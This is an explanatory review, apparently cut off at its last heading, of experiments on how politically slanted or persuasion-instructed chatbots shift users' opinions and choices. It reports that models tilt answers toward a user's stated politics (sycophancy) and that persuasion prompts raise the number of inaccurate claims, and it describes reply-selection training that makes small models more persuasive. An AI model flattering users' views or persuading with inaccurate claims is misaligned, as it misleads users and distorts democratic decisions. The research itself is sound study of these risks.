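# Effects of politically slanted LLM output on users' views and decisions

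## How the influence of a slanted chatbot is measured

Large language models (LLMs) are programs that generate text for chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People ask these chatbots political questions, such as what a ballot proposal would do, whether a tax is fair, or how a city should spend its money. The answers often have a political slant, meaning that the model's output consistently tends to favour one political side. Slant can appear in open recommendations or in framing, which is the choice of which aspects of an issue to stress, such as safety or fairness.

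Public debate about slanted chatbots tends to merge three questions that need different evidence: whether the output is slanted, whether it changes what users think or do, and whether that change is harmful. Researchers can test for slant without involving users, by putting a fixed set of questions to a model and scoring the answers (an audit). Measuring influence requires an experiment on people, because users of a strongly slanted model may already agree with it or discount what they read, and even a carefully balanced briefing may change many people's minds. A clear shift in opinion still doesn't establish harm, since people may change their minds for good reasons, such as learning what a policy costs.

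Judging whether a chatbot's influence is harmful requires a standard from outside the experiment. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) proposed using the deliberative poll as that standard. Such a poll surveys a random sample of citizens before and after they study and discuss an issue with balanced materials. They argue that it counts in a chatbot's favour if it changes people's views the way such deliberation does. Someone who cares most about factual accuracy, or an even balance between parties, could reasonably choose another standard.

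### What slant current models show

Most recent models lean left on questionnaires. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, partly with 1,540 questions from surveys of the US public. Depending on the model, answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 57 to 63 percent of the questions, and on 75 to 82 percent of those that most divide the parties. When they added a sentence in which the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, the share of answers closer to Democrats' on the 500 most partisan questions fell by 28 to 62 percentage points, leaving all six models closer to Republicans overall. A matching sentence from a progressive Democrat made little difference. This pattern suggests sycophancy, a model's tendency to give users the answers they seem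 to want.

A model's measured lean also depends on the test. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire and got centre-left answers from all of them. When Barmettler put 48 real Swiss referendums to leading models, their yes or no answers agreed most with the recommendations of centrist and centre-right parties. But the centre-left lean does not always disappear on concrete questions. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) reports centre-left tendencies on real motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments.

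Wording also affects the result. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that swapping one contested term for another, without changing the substance of the question, reversed the favoured side in 16.9 percent of matched pairs for open-weight models (those anyone can download) and 4.2 percent for closed ones. "Left" does not describe every slant. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) found that the Chinese model DeepSeek consistently supported the Chinese government's position where the other eight models mostly opposed it. The lean may also be changing. *Changing Tunes* repeatedly questioned models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI over 36 weeks and recorded generally neutral answers with a small drift to the right.

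A published slant score is a poor guide to the slant that participants in an experiment will see. A conservative who mentions her politics in the third message may then get replies quite different from those the auditors scored.

### Three experimental designs

In an **assigned slant** design, researchers give a model hidden instructions to favour one side and randomly assign people to different versions. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, built liberal, conservative and neutral chatbots this way from GPT-3.5-turbo. Because the model, interface and topics stay the same, a difference in users' views afterwards can be attributed to the instructions. This design provides the clearest evidence that slant can influence people. It doesn't show how strong a slant people meet in daily life, because the experimenter chooses the strength. Fisher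 and colleagues, for example, added instructions for each topic to make sure the bias came through.

In a **default slant** design, researchers test a model as its developer released it, without instructing it to take a side. Hewitt and colleagues did this when they had people discuss policy proposals with six widely used models. The design is realistic because it tests products that people actually use, but without further comparisons it cannot show what caused a change in views. A user who moves left after talking to a left-leaning model may have responded to the slant, or to facts that would have moved her the same way had she read them in an encyclopedia.

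In **instructed persuasion** experiments, researchers tell the model to win the user over to a stated position. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models try to get people to sign real petitions. These experiments measure capability, meaning how much a model can influence people when instructed to. They are informative about a campaign or government that would use a chatbot as an advocate, but much less so about an assistant that gives slanted answers to factual questions, since a slanted answer is a different treatment from a sustained effort to obtain a signature.

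### Calculating the persuasive effect

All three designs can use the same arithmetic. The persuasive effect is the difference in average opinion, after the conversation, between people who had it and a control group, which gets some comparison task. Where researchers also measured opinion beforehand, they can write it as a difference between two changes:

persuasive effect = (treated group after − treated group before) − (control group after − control group before)

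Suppose agreement is measured on a scale from 0 to 100, and the treated group moves from 50 to 60 while the control group moves from 50 to 52. The effect is (60 − 50) − (52 − 50) = 8 points. The control group's change is subtracted because it happened without the political conversation. People in that group may have thought the issue over between the two surveys, or just answered a little differently the second time. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, apart from chance, and here both start at 50, so the difference between their final scores, 60 − 52, is also 8.

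Subtracting the control group's change can alter a conclusion. Hewitt and colleagues found that opinions spread further apart after the chats. This result was clear when they compared opinions before and after (p < 0.01), but doubtful when they compared the change with the control group's (p = 0.07). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if only chance were at work, and researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05.

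An average can also hide large changes in individual users' views. If half the users move up 10 points and the other half move down 10, the average persuasive effect is zero even though every user's view changed.

### Why the choice of control group matters

The same treated group can yield very different effects depending on who stands next to it. Suppose the invented experiment had more groups:

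| Group (invented figures) | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted model, political topic | 50 | 60 | +10 |
| Neutral model, same topic | 50 | 57 | +7 |
| Chat about an unrelated subject | 50 | 52 | +2 |

The effect is 8 points when the slanted chatbot is compared with the unrelated chat. Hewitt and colleagues used this kind of control, a conversation about travel, and a writing task would serve the same purpose. This comparison measures the effect of the whole political conversation: the facts, the arguments, the time spent thinking about the issue, and the slant. The effect is 3 points against the neutral model, and only that figure measures the effect of the slant alone. A headline saying that "biased AI shifts opinion by 8 points" would wrongly attribute the whole conversation's effect to the bias.

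Researchers can also compare two models with opposite slants. If a group that talked to a model slanted the other way ended at 51, the gap between the two groups would be 9 points. This comparison also isolates the effect of slant, but it measures the combined effect of both models. Without a neutral group, researchers can't tell how much each one contributed.

The measured influence of a slanted chatbot can depend on what it is compared with. In a study by Fisher and colleagues, the neutral chatbot itself moved both Democrats and Republicans in the liberal direction on topics that liberals tend to support, and the liberal chatbot moved them no further. The liberal slant therefore had no effect relative to the neutral model, though the same conversations might well have shown a sizeable effect relative to a chat about travel. The neutral model had declined to take a stance on 76 percent of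 the items in the Political Compass Test, a common ideology questionnaire, so a model can be highly neutral by that measure and still shift users' opinions.

### What the experiments count as a change

Most experiments ask people how far they agree with a statement. The scales differ (Fisher and colleagues used 7 steps, Hewitt and colleagues 0 to 10), so readers have to convert the results before comparing them. One step on a 0 to 10 scale, for example, is 10 points out of 100. Some results cannot be converted. Fisher and colleagues report changes in opinion as coefficients from an ordinal logistic regression, where a coefficient of 1 means that the odds of a shift in the given direction are multiplied by about 2.7, not that opinions moved one step on the scale.

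Other outcomes are closer to a decision. *Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which LLM messages influenced which candidate people preferred. A stated preference is closer to a vote than a policy rating is, but it is still a survey answer. Fisher and colleagues had participants play a mayor who divides money among public safety, education, veterans and welfare. This task forces a trade-off that an agreement scale does not, although the money is imaginary.

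A few studies record real actions. Hackenburg and colleagues counted a petition as signed only if the participant went to a separate website and entered a name and email address, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) includes an experiment on giving real money to charity. Measuring actions is worthwhile because Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between a chatbot version's effect on attitudes and its effect on signing. Agreement scales may therefore predict behavior poorly.

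### Limits the studies share

Nearly all of this evidence comes from paid participants, often recruited through Prolific, a website for online studies. Paid participants read the answers and stay to the end. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that this attention is partly captive and may be hard to get outside a survey. The conversations are also short, averaging about 10 minutes in Hewitt and colleagues' study and 7 in Hackenburg and colleagues', and researchers normally measure opinion as soon as the chat ends.

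Experiments that hold participants' attention and measure their views right after the chat probably make the effects look larger than they would be in ordinary life. But a single short chat cannot show the effect of consulting the same slanted assistant every working day for a year, which could be larger.

A further problem, particularly with assigned slant, is that participants usually do not know the model favours a side, whereas the public has heard many complaints about biased AI. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), a chatbot argued against people's misconceptions. Of those who were told nothing about bias, 34.4 percent fully reversed their view, compared with 22.1 percent of those who received the study's stronger message that the model was politically biased.

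Field data cannot easily fill these gaps. Chatbots change often and researchers usually cannot recover their past answers, so nobody can study after an election how those answers affected the vote (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

### Two yardsticks from older media

An effect of 8 points is hard to interpret without a comparison. The best-known estimate for a slanted news source comes from *The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2006), which concluded that the conservative US channel had convinced 3 to 8 percent of its viewers to vote Republican. Between 1996 and 2000, some cable companies carried Fox News and others did not, for reasons that had little to do with local politics. Across 9,256 towns, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns that had gained the channel than in those that had not.

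DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated the share of Fox News viewers persuaded to vote Republican by dividing the extra votes by the extra audience. In one estimate, cable access to the channel raised the Republican vote share by 0.42 percentage points and the Fox audience by 12.7 points, which gives 3.4 percent after a small correction for turnout and party mix. The result depends heavily on who counts as a viewer. The 3 to 8 percent range counts anyone who recalled watching in the past week, while the range is 11 to 28 percent when only people who watched for at least half an hour are counted.

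This figure is a persuasion rate, the share of the not-yet-convinced audience that the source wins over, and it should not be set directly beside a percentage-point effect. In an experiment where everyone in the treated group has the chat, the conversion is simple:

persuasion rate = (share in favour, treated − share in favour, control) ÷ (1 − share in favour, control)

If 40 percent of a control group back a candidate and 45 percent of the chatbot group do, the persuasive effect is 5 points. The persuasion rate is those 5 points divided by the 60 percent of the control group who did not back the candidate, or about 8 percent. Researchers cannot calculate this rate from an average on an agreement scale, because they cannot tell from the average how many people changed sides.

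Election campaigns provide a much lower benchmark. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2017) combines 49 field experiments on contact such as canvassing. Its best estimate of the effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections is zero. Persuasion appeared in only two rare circumstances. The first was when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and campaigns spent heavily on finding persuadable voters. The second was when contact took place long before election day and its effect was measured immediately, but that effect decayed. Chatbot experiments also mostly measure effects immediately, so a large effect minutes after a conversation is compatible with no effect on votes months later.

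## What slanted chatbots did to users' views and choices

In 2024, two teams tested whether a chatbot's political slant changes its users' minds. Fisher and colleagues gave a model a slant and compared it with a neutral version. Potter, Lai and colleagues, in *Hidden Persuaders*, had voters talk to models that already favoured one presidential candidate. Both teams' figures describe models that are now several generations old. In 2026, Hewitt and colleagues tested newer models and compared the resulting changes in opinion with those that follow public deliberation.

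### Opinions on unfamiliar topics

Fisher and colleagues recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats and chose four topics on which few Americans have firm views. Conservatives tend to support covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage, and unilateralism, or acting abroad without regard to what other countries want. Liberals tend to support zoning for multifamily housing and the Lacey Act of 1900, a law against wildlife trafficking. Each participant discussed one conservative and one liberal topic.

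The slanted models had hidden instructions to respond as a "radical" Republican or Democrat, to support or oppose the topic accordingly, and to avoid words that would reveal their politics. Most participants approached the models as they would a search engine, and about 81 percent opened by asking what the topic was.

One Republican participant initially agreed with expanding multifamily zoning and told the conservative model that such housing would help people who can't afford to buy. The model agreed, then listed overcrowding, traffic and falling property values. By the end, the participant wrote that the model had raised things they hadn't thought about, and they changed their answer from "agree" to "strongly disagree". In this case, the slant seems to have worked mostly through which considerations the model mentioned.

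The table shows how far each slanted model moved people compared with the neutral one. A positive coefficient means a more conservative shift, which on the liberal topics means less support. Raising e (about 2.718) to the power of a coefficient gives the odds ratio. For Democrats who discussed a conservative topic with the conservative model, the coefficient is 0.98, so the odds ratio is about 2.7.

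| Topic | Participants | Model's slant | Coefficient | Odds of a more conservative shift, relative to the neutral model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | Democrats | Liberal | −0.85 | 0.43 times |
| Conservative | Democrats | Conservative | 0.98 | 2.7 times |
| Conservative | Republicans | Liberal | −0.79 | 0.45 times |
| Conservative | Republicans | Conservative | 0.19 | no clear effect |
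| Liberal | Democrats | Liberal | 0.01 | no clear effect |
| Liberal | Democrats | Conservative | 1.44 | 4.2 times |
| Liberal | Republicans | Liberal | 0.20 | no clear effect |
| Liberal | Republicans | Conservative | 1.42 | 4.1 times |

The 2.7 figure multiplies the odds, not the probability. If half of the Democrats with the neutral model shifted past some point on the scale, their odds of doing so were 1 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 2.7 gives 2.7 to 1, or a probability of about 73 percent. The estimate is rough because each combination of party and model had only about 50 people. The data are compatible with odds from about 1.3 to 5.4 times as high.

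Three of the eight comparisons show no clear effect, and in all three the model argued for something its users may already have been ready to support. Fisher and colleagues suggest that Republicans had little room to become more favourable to conservative topics. On the liberal topics, the neutral model already moved users toward liberal views, which left the liberal model little to add. The researchers think this happened because the topics were obscure and no politician had told partisans what to think. For example, a conservative who learns that the Lacey Act carries criminal penalties may well like it. These null results are therefore weak evidence that people can resist a slant.

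### Dividing a city budget

In the mayor's budget task, participants proposed a split of the money, received the model's comments, discussed them and then submitted a final split. The conservative model was instructed to favor more money for public safety and veterans, and the liberal model to favor more for education and welfare. Participants treated the chatbot more like an adviser here, and 48 percent asked for its opinion, compared with about 6 percent in the other task.

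The largest average changes, in percentage points of the budget, came from people whose party was opposed to the model's slant:

| | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats with the conservative model | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans with the liberal model | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

These changes are measured from before the chat to after it, so they include any shift that a neutral model would also have produced. Fisher and colleagues also compared each slanted model with the neutral one. Among Democrats, the changes on education and veterans differed significantly from those with the neutral model (p < 0.01 for both), but the changes on public safety (p = 0.13) and welfare (p = 0.08) did not. Among Republicans who used the liberal model, the cut to public safety and the increase for education differed significantly, but the small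 cut for veterans did not. Across both parties and both slants, 12 of the 16 comparisons were significant.

Fisher and colleagues also used GPT-4 to label the rhetoric in these conversations. The slanted and neutral models did not differ significantly in their use of persuasion techniques, such as repetition or appeals to authority. Their framing did differ, with the conservative model emphasizing security and safety more and the liberal model emphasizing fairness and equality more. A reader looking for pushy language would probably have missed this difference. The analysis doesn't show that framing caused the changes in the budgets, because the experiment didn't vary framing separately from the advice about where the money should go.

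### Who moved, and whether noticing the bias helped

Fisher and colleagues' results support the claim that a slanted model can move people across party lines, but not the claim in their discussion that people who shared the model's politics shifted even more strongly than others. On conservative topics, the conservative model moved Democrats and had no clear effect on Republicans. On liberal topics, it moved the two parties almost equally, with coefficients of 1.44 and 1.42. The liberal model's effects on conservative topics were also nearly equal, at −0.85 for Democrats and −0.79 for Republicans. In the budget task, the biggest changes came from people who opposed the model's politics, who probably had more room to move.

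The finding about awareness of bias is harder to interpret. Of the participants who used a slanted model, 54 percent said afterwards that the models were probably or definitely biased. Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference between these participants and those who hadn't noticed the bias, and concluded that recognising it did not protect people.

Their test is poorly suited to that conclusion. They added noticing the slant to the regression as a separate term, which measures whether people who noticed moved further left or right overall. If noticing helps people resist, those who noticed would end up more conservative than other users of the liberal model and more liberal than other users of the conservative model. These differences would largely cancel out in a single term. Testing for protection requires estimating each slanted model's effect separately for people who noticed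 and people who didn't, and even that test would have been weak with about 100 people who noticed.

The same problem affects the more hopeful finding that Democrats who rated themselves knowledgeable about AI were less influenced on conservative topics. The coefficient shows that they moved in a more liberal direction overall, not that either slant affected them less. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* found that warning users in advance that a model was biased weakened persuasion, but realising this during or after a chat is not the same as being warned beforehand.

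### Voters and the 2024 presidential race

Potter and colleagues studied the slant chatbots already had, rather than adding one for the experiment. In a simulated election between Joe Biden and Donald Trump, 16 of the 18 chatbot models they tested chose Biden in all 100 runs. They then recruited 935 registered US voters in May and June 2024, while Biden was still the expected Democratic nominee. Of these, 695 had five exchanges with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B or GPT-4 Turbo, and the other 240 wrote about political questions without a chatbot.

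The models had no instruction to persuade anyone or to favour a candidate, but hidden instructions required them to lead the discussion and to include their own "subjective thoughts" on the candidates' policies in every reply. An assistant that would normally avoid giving an opinion on a candidate therefore had to give one, which may have made the slant more visible than in ordinary use.

Participants divided 100 percent between Biden and Trump to show which way they leaned. After the chats, the average leaning towards Biden rose from 50.8 to 52.4 percent, while his lead in votes widened from 0.7 to 4.6 percent of the sample. The second change looks much larger, partly because each point that shifts from Trump to Biden widens the lead by two points. Measured as a lead, the average leaning towards Biden grew from 1.6 points (50.8 − 49.2) to 4.8 points (52.4 − 47.6). This 3.2-point increase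 is close to the 3.9-point increase in his lead in votes.

The remaining difference comes from turning leanings into votes. Potter and colleagues counted anyone above 50 percent for a candidate as that candidate's voter and anyone at exactly 50 as neutral. Only 36 of the 695 people changed category:

| Change | People | Effect on Biden's lead, in votes |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral to Biden | 16 | +16 |
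| Trump to neutral | 8 | +8 |
| Trump to Biden | 5 | +10 |
| Biden to neutral | 5 | −5 |
| Neutral to Trump | 2 | −2 |
| Total | 36 | +27 |

Biden began with 317 votes to Trump's 312, a lead of 5 out of 695, or 0.7 percent. He ended with 333 to 301, a lead of 32, or 4.6 percent. Neutral voters were less than a tenth of the sample but accounted for 14 of the 27 votes added to his lead, because any movement away from 50 counted as a whole vote for them. Of the 58 Trump supporters who leaned less towards him afterwards, by 16 points on average, only 13 stopped counting as his voters. The result doesn't depend on the exact cutoff, since the lead still grew from 0.3 to 3.7 percent when the researchers treated everyone between 40 and 60 percent as neutral.

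The lead in votes is a before-and-after figure that doesn't subtract the change in a control group. For average leanings, Potter and colleagues found that the chats raised support for Biden by 1.5 to 2.3 points more than the control group's writing task did. This is good evidence that the conversations had a small effect, measured minutes later. Biden left the race in July, so nobody could check these stated leanings against actual votes for him.

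### Did the slant cause the shift?

Potter and colleagues had no group that discussed the candidates with a neutral model, and they acknowledge that they can't tell which feature of the chats influenced people, though their data contain some clues.

GPT-4's replies were the least favourable to Biden but had the largest estimated effect, at 2.3 points, while Llama 3's were the most favourable and had the smallest, at 1.5. This is weak evidence against slant as the main cause, since the most slanted model should then have had the largest effect. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.7, so the differences could easily be chance. Heavy slant may also have put off some people it might otherwise have moved. Fifteen Trump supporters became more favourable to Trump after the chat, and Trump supporters who held firm or hardened often complained that the model was biased.

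Among the 66 neutral voters the pattern was the opposite, and this is the study's best evidence that slant mattered. The more a model's replies favoured Biden, the more these voters moved towards him (p = 0.002). Llama 3 raised their average leaning from 50 to 57 percent, Claude 3 raised it to 52.6, and GPT-4 produced no significant change.

This evidence still falls short of proof, because the researchers randomly assigned people to models, not to particular replies. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) explains that random assignment identifies the effect of being given a certain kind of conversation, but what takes place in it also depends on the person. A voter who was already warming to Biden might have written messages that drew more favourable replies. The models did favour Biden more strongly when talking to his supporters. Comparing the three models avoids this problem,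 but the comparison is very imprecise because each model had only about 22 neutral voters.

Something in the conversations favoured Biden, possibly the slant or facts that people hadn't known. If the chats had only made people less certain, Biden's supporters should have drifted towards Trump, but their average leaning towards Biden stayed at 93.1 percent, while Trump supporters' rose from 8.1 to 10.6 percent. Ratings of both candidates rose after the chats, Biden's more than Trump's, which suggests that participants heard good things about each.

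Information alone could move users' views to the left. For *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had 1,147 people in the UK research issues such as immigration and climate change. Chatbots and search engines were equally effective at increasing belief in true claims and reducing belief in false ones. Agreement with progressive views also rose by about the same amount in both groups, so a leftward shift after a chat need not come from anything specific to chatbots, though search results may have a slant of their own.

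Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, studied accounts of a 1919 general strike in Seattle and student protests in 1968. According to AlphaGalileo's news release *AI's hidden bias*, 1,912 people read either GPT-4o's default summaries or the Wikipedia entries. The release describes the effects on opinion as modest but capable of adding up for frequent users. Because both groups read about the same events, this is better evidence for the influence of default slant than a comparison with a writing task. The texts may still have contained different facts, and choosing which facts to include is itself a form of slant.

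These studies support the claim that default slant has some influence on users, especially those without a firm view, but they do not show how much. An experiment that gave voters the same model in its default state and in a neutral version, with the facts held as constant as possible, would measure that influence much better.

### Newer models and the comparison with deliberation

Hewitt and colleagues instead examined whether the influence of default models resembles a kind of influence most people would accept. Their 4,088 US participants discussed 65 proposals, including a wealth tax, new nuclear plants, photo identification for voters and rules for chatbots. Each person used one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. The models' only hidden instruction in these discussions was not to reveal their name or maker. Participants started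 with an editable message asking the model to help them explore their own views, which may have produced more balanced replies than a blunt question would.

Hewitt and colleagues compared the average change in support for each proposal after the chats with the change in four deliberative polls, held between 2019 and 2023, that had covered the same proposals. The two changes were positively correlated, both for US political issues (p = 0.02) and for the chatbot rules (p = 0.01). People who chatted about travel showed no such pattern, so the correlation depended on discussing the issues.

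About 44 percent of participants said the conversation had changed their views. On the US political issues, individual answers moved by an average of 0.94 points in either direction on the 0 to 10 scale. This is modest compared with the effects of chatbots instructed to persuade, and it includes the normal variation in how people answer the same question twice.

The correlation suggests that some of this influence is benign. Participants in a deliberative poll can question competing experts, and few people would call it manipulation if they changed their minds as a result. If a chat moves opinion on a proposal in the same direction, it may have given users some of the same facts and arguments. A shift in opinion after a chat is therefore not enough on its own to show harm.

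This standard is open to several objections, and Hewitt and colleagues raise many of them. Experts choose the briefing materials for a deliberative poll and could introduce bias. Polls also go out of date, which is why the researchers left out immigration. A model might sometimes inform people better than the poll did, and the comparison would then count against the model. Similar changes can also come from different processes, such as careful argument or flattery.

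Another weakness is that the test relies on a correlation, so a model that moved people in the same directions as deliberation but three times as far would score just as well. If deliberation moved opinion left on most of these proposals, a left-slanted model could also do well because of its slant.

The six models had very similar effects. Differences appeared on only one of the 12 topics, US emissions targets, and were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Participants rated GPT-5 as less accurate, compelling and enjoyable than most of the other models, yet it influenced them about as much as the others did. Similar effects could mean that slant matters little, or that all six models have much the same slant. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it had no deliberately neutral model for comparison.

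The chats and the polls clearly differed in their effects on polarization. Deliberation had narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on the 0 to 10 scale, while the chats left it essentially unchanged (+0.03, p = 0.71). Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy may be the reason, though they did not test it. In a deliberative poll, people have to listen to fellow citizens who disagree with them, whereas someone alone with a chatbot hears the other side only if the model brings it up.

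## How far deliberate AI persuasion moves people, and why

In December 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues reported the largest experiments on chatbots and political opinion in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. Across three experiments, 76,977 UK adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. The researchers told each model to persuade the participant of a stated position, an instruction the models in Hewitt and colleagues' experiment did not have. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the chat.

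The average persuasive effect across all the versions tested was 9.4 points, rising to 15.2 among people who initially disagreed with the position. Much of this effect did not require a conversation. A 200-word message written by GPT-4.5 moved readers by 6.9 points, and talking to the model added another 3.6. For GPT-4o, conversation added 2.9 points.

These effects are large even compared with those of campaign advertising. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) measured how chatbots and a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds changed support for letting illegal immigrants in the US qualify for the lower college fees that states charge their residents. Chatbots raised the share of people in favour by 20.3 percentage points, and the video by 13.5.

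The figure for the video is a reason for caution, because field experiments have found that campaign contact has an average effect of about zero on general-election votes. People may change their minds more easily about college fees than about a candidate, but the paid survey setting probably explains part of the difference between the results, and the chatbot figures come from the same setting.

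### What makes a model more persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues varied the models, their training and their instructions. The table shows how much each change added to the persuasive effect.

| Change | Added effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.5 |
| Choosing each reply for its predicted persuasiveness (open-weight models) | +2.3 |
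| Telling the model to supply facts, instead of only to be persuasive | +2.3 |
| Ten times as much computation in the model's first training | +1.6 |
| Giving the model information about the user | +0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, are thought to be the same size, so the researchers attribute the difference between them to post-training, the later training that shapes how a model answers. Their estimates imply that a hundredfold increase in computation would add only 3.2 points, slightly less than the update did.

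The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. In the method that worked, the model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the user saw only the one that a second model predicted would change their opinion most. According to the 2025 preprint, this raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Someone with modest resources could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without relying on a large AI company. The method added only about 0.6 points to commercial models that their developers had already post-trained.

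Personalization mattered least, despite widespread fears about individually tailored political messages. Some models received the participant's opening rating and reasons, and others were also trained on details such as age, gender and party. Personalization added an average of 0.43 points to the 8.5-point effect measured without it.

Combining the most effective choices gave an estimated effect of 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who initially disagreed. The 15.9-point estimate is probably closer to what a determined campaign could achieve in such a survey than the 9.4-point average, which includes many weak models and poor strategies.

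### Why supplying facts works

In each conversation, the model received one of eight persuasion strategies at random. The basic prompt was just to be as persuasive as possible, while others were to use storytelling or arguments based on moral values. The prompt to supply facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared to 8.3 for the basic prompt. Some of the psychological strategies did worse than the basic prompt.

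Hackenburg and colleagues explain this result by information density, the number of checkable factual claims a model makes in a conversation. Prompting for facts increased this number. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when prompted this way and fewer than 10 with other prompts. Strategies that produced more claims tended to persuade more, by about 0.3 points per additional claim. Other changes that made models more persuasive, including the method of selecting replies, usually increased the number of claims too. Information density accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasive effect between conditions, and 75 percent among models post-trained by their developers.

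The number of claims seems to be only part of the explanation. In the open-weight models, selecting replies for persuasiveness added 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, that would add about 0.35 points, but the actual gain was 2.3 points. The selected replies must have been better in some other way, perhaps because they contained more relevant facts.

A contest against expert humans provides stronger evidence that volume matters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compared AI models with 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, but the AI models still beat them by 4.6 points.

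The models wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. In a second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place. The unrestricted models still beat them by 4.1 points. When the researchers limited the models to roughly human speed and message length, the advantage disappeared (0.0 points, 95 percent confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6).

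The restriction reduced the models' output from about 37 checkable claims per conversation to 12. Users' ratings of the strength of the arguments and of how much they had learned fell by almost 12 points out of 100, and their ratings of feeling understood fell by about 7. Speed, length and number of claims all changed together, so this experiment can't show that facts alone made the difference. However, in a separate analysis that included both word count and number of claims, the number of claims was more closely associated with persuasion.

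The prompt for facts does not make every model more persuasive. When Chen and colleagues used the same prompt in the US, it made no clear difference on average, and it cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points. The information mechanism is still a well-supported explanation of why many chatbots persuade.

### The cost in accuracy

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The model rated 81 percent of the claims as accurate. But the prompt that made models most persuasive, which asked for facts, also made some of them less accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, 62 percent of claims were accurate with that prompt, compared with 78 percent with other prompts.

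The change is larger when measured by the number of inaccurate claims per conversation. A user of the fact-prompted model would see more than 25 claims, 38 percent of them inaccurate, or at least nine inaccurate claims. A user who saw fewer than 10 claims, 22 percent of them inaccurate, would see about two inaccurate claims at most. The first user would also see more claims that were accurate, so it is hard to say which user would end up better informed.

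False claims don't seem to make a model more persuasive. When the researchers explicitly told a large Llama model to make up information, it was no more persuasive than with the ordinary prompt for facts. This is a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all conditions, inaccurate claims also added no persuasion once the total number of claims was taken into account. A model prompted for more and more evidence probably makes false claims because it runs out of accurate ones.

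Users have trouble noticing inaccurate claims. In the contest with debaters, participants were barely more likely to think their partner had lied or made things up when a larger share of the partner's claims were inaccurate (r = 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

### Choosing between candidates

Policy opinions may be easier to change than votes. In a companion study published in *Nature* in December 2025, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested AI persuasion on candidate preferences in the US, Canada and Poland. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* describes the US experiment, in which more than 2,000 adults rated their preference from 0 to 100 and then talked to a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. David Rand, a senior author of both papers, said preferences shifted "a couple of percentage points" towards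 the model's candidate. Many participants still felt persuaded a month later.

The shifts were larger among about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland. The largest were among 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot proposal to legalize psychedelic drugs. This fits experiments on slanted models, where people were easiest to sway on subjects they hadn't made up their minds about. Across the elections, people who knew less about politics were also easier to persuade.

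Here too, models that did not use evidence persuaded less. But in all three countries, models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones. According to Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai concluded in a commentary on the study that such inaccuracies can spread unevenly even when models are explicitly told to stay truthful. So voters might not get equally reliable information from two campaigns that use the same chatbot with the same instructions.

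### How much of the effect lasts

One month after the first UK experiment, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recontacted participants who had talked to GPT-4o and found that between 36 and 42 percent of the original effect on their opinions remained.

The later contest with human experts had a longer follow-up, in which 2,782 participants answered again five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

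Most of the change therefore fades, but the part that survives suggests that participants were not just giving the answers they thought researchers wanted, since they would have had little reason to keep doing so months later. Nobody has yet shown whether regular conversations would renew the effect, add to it or become less persuasive over time.

### From opinions to actions

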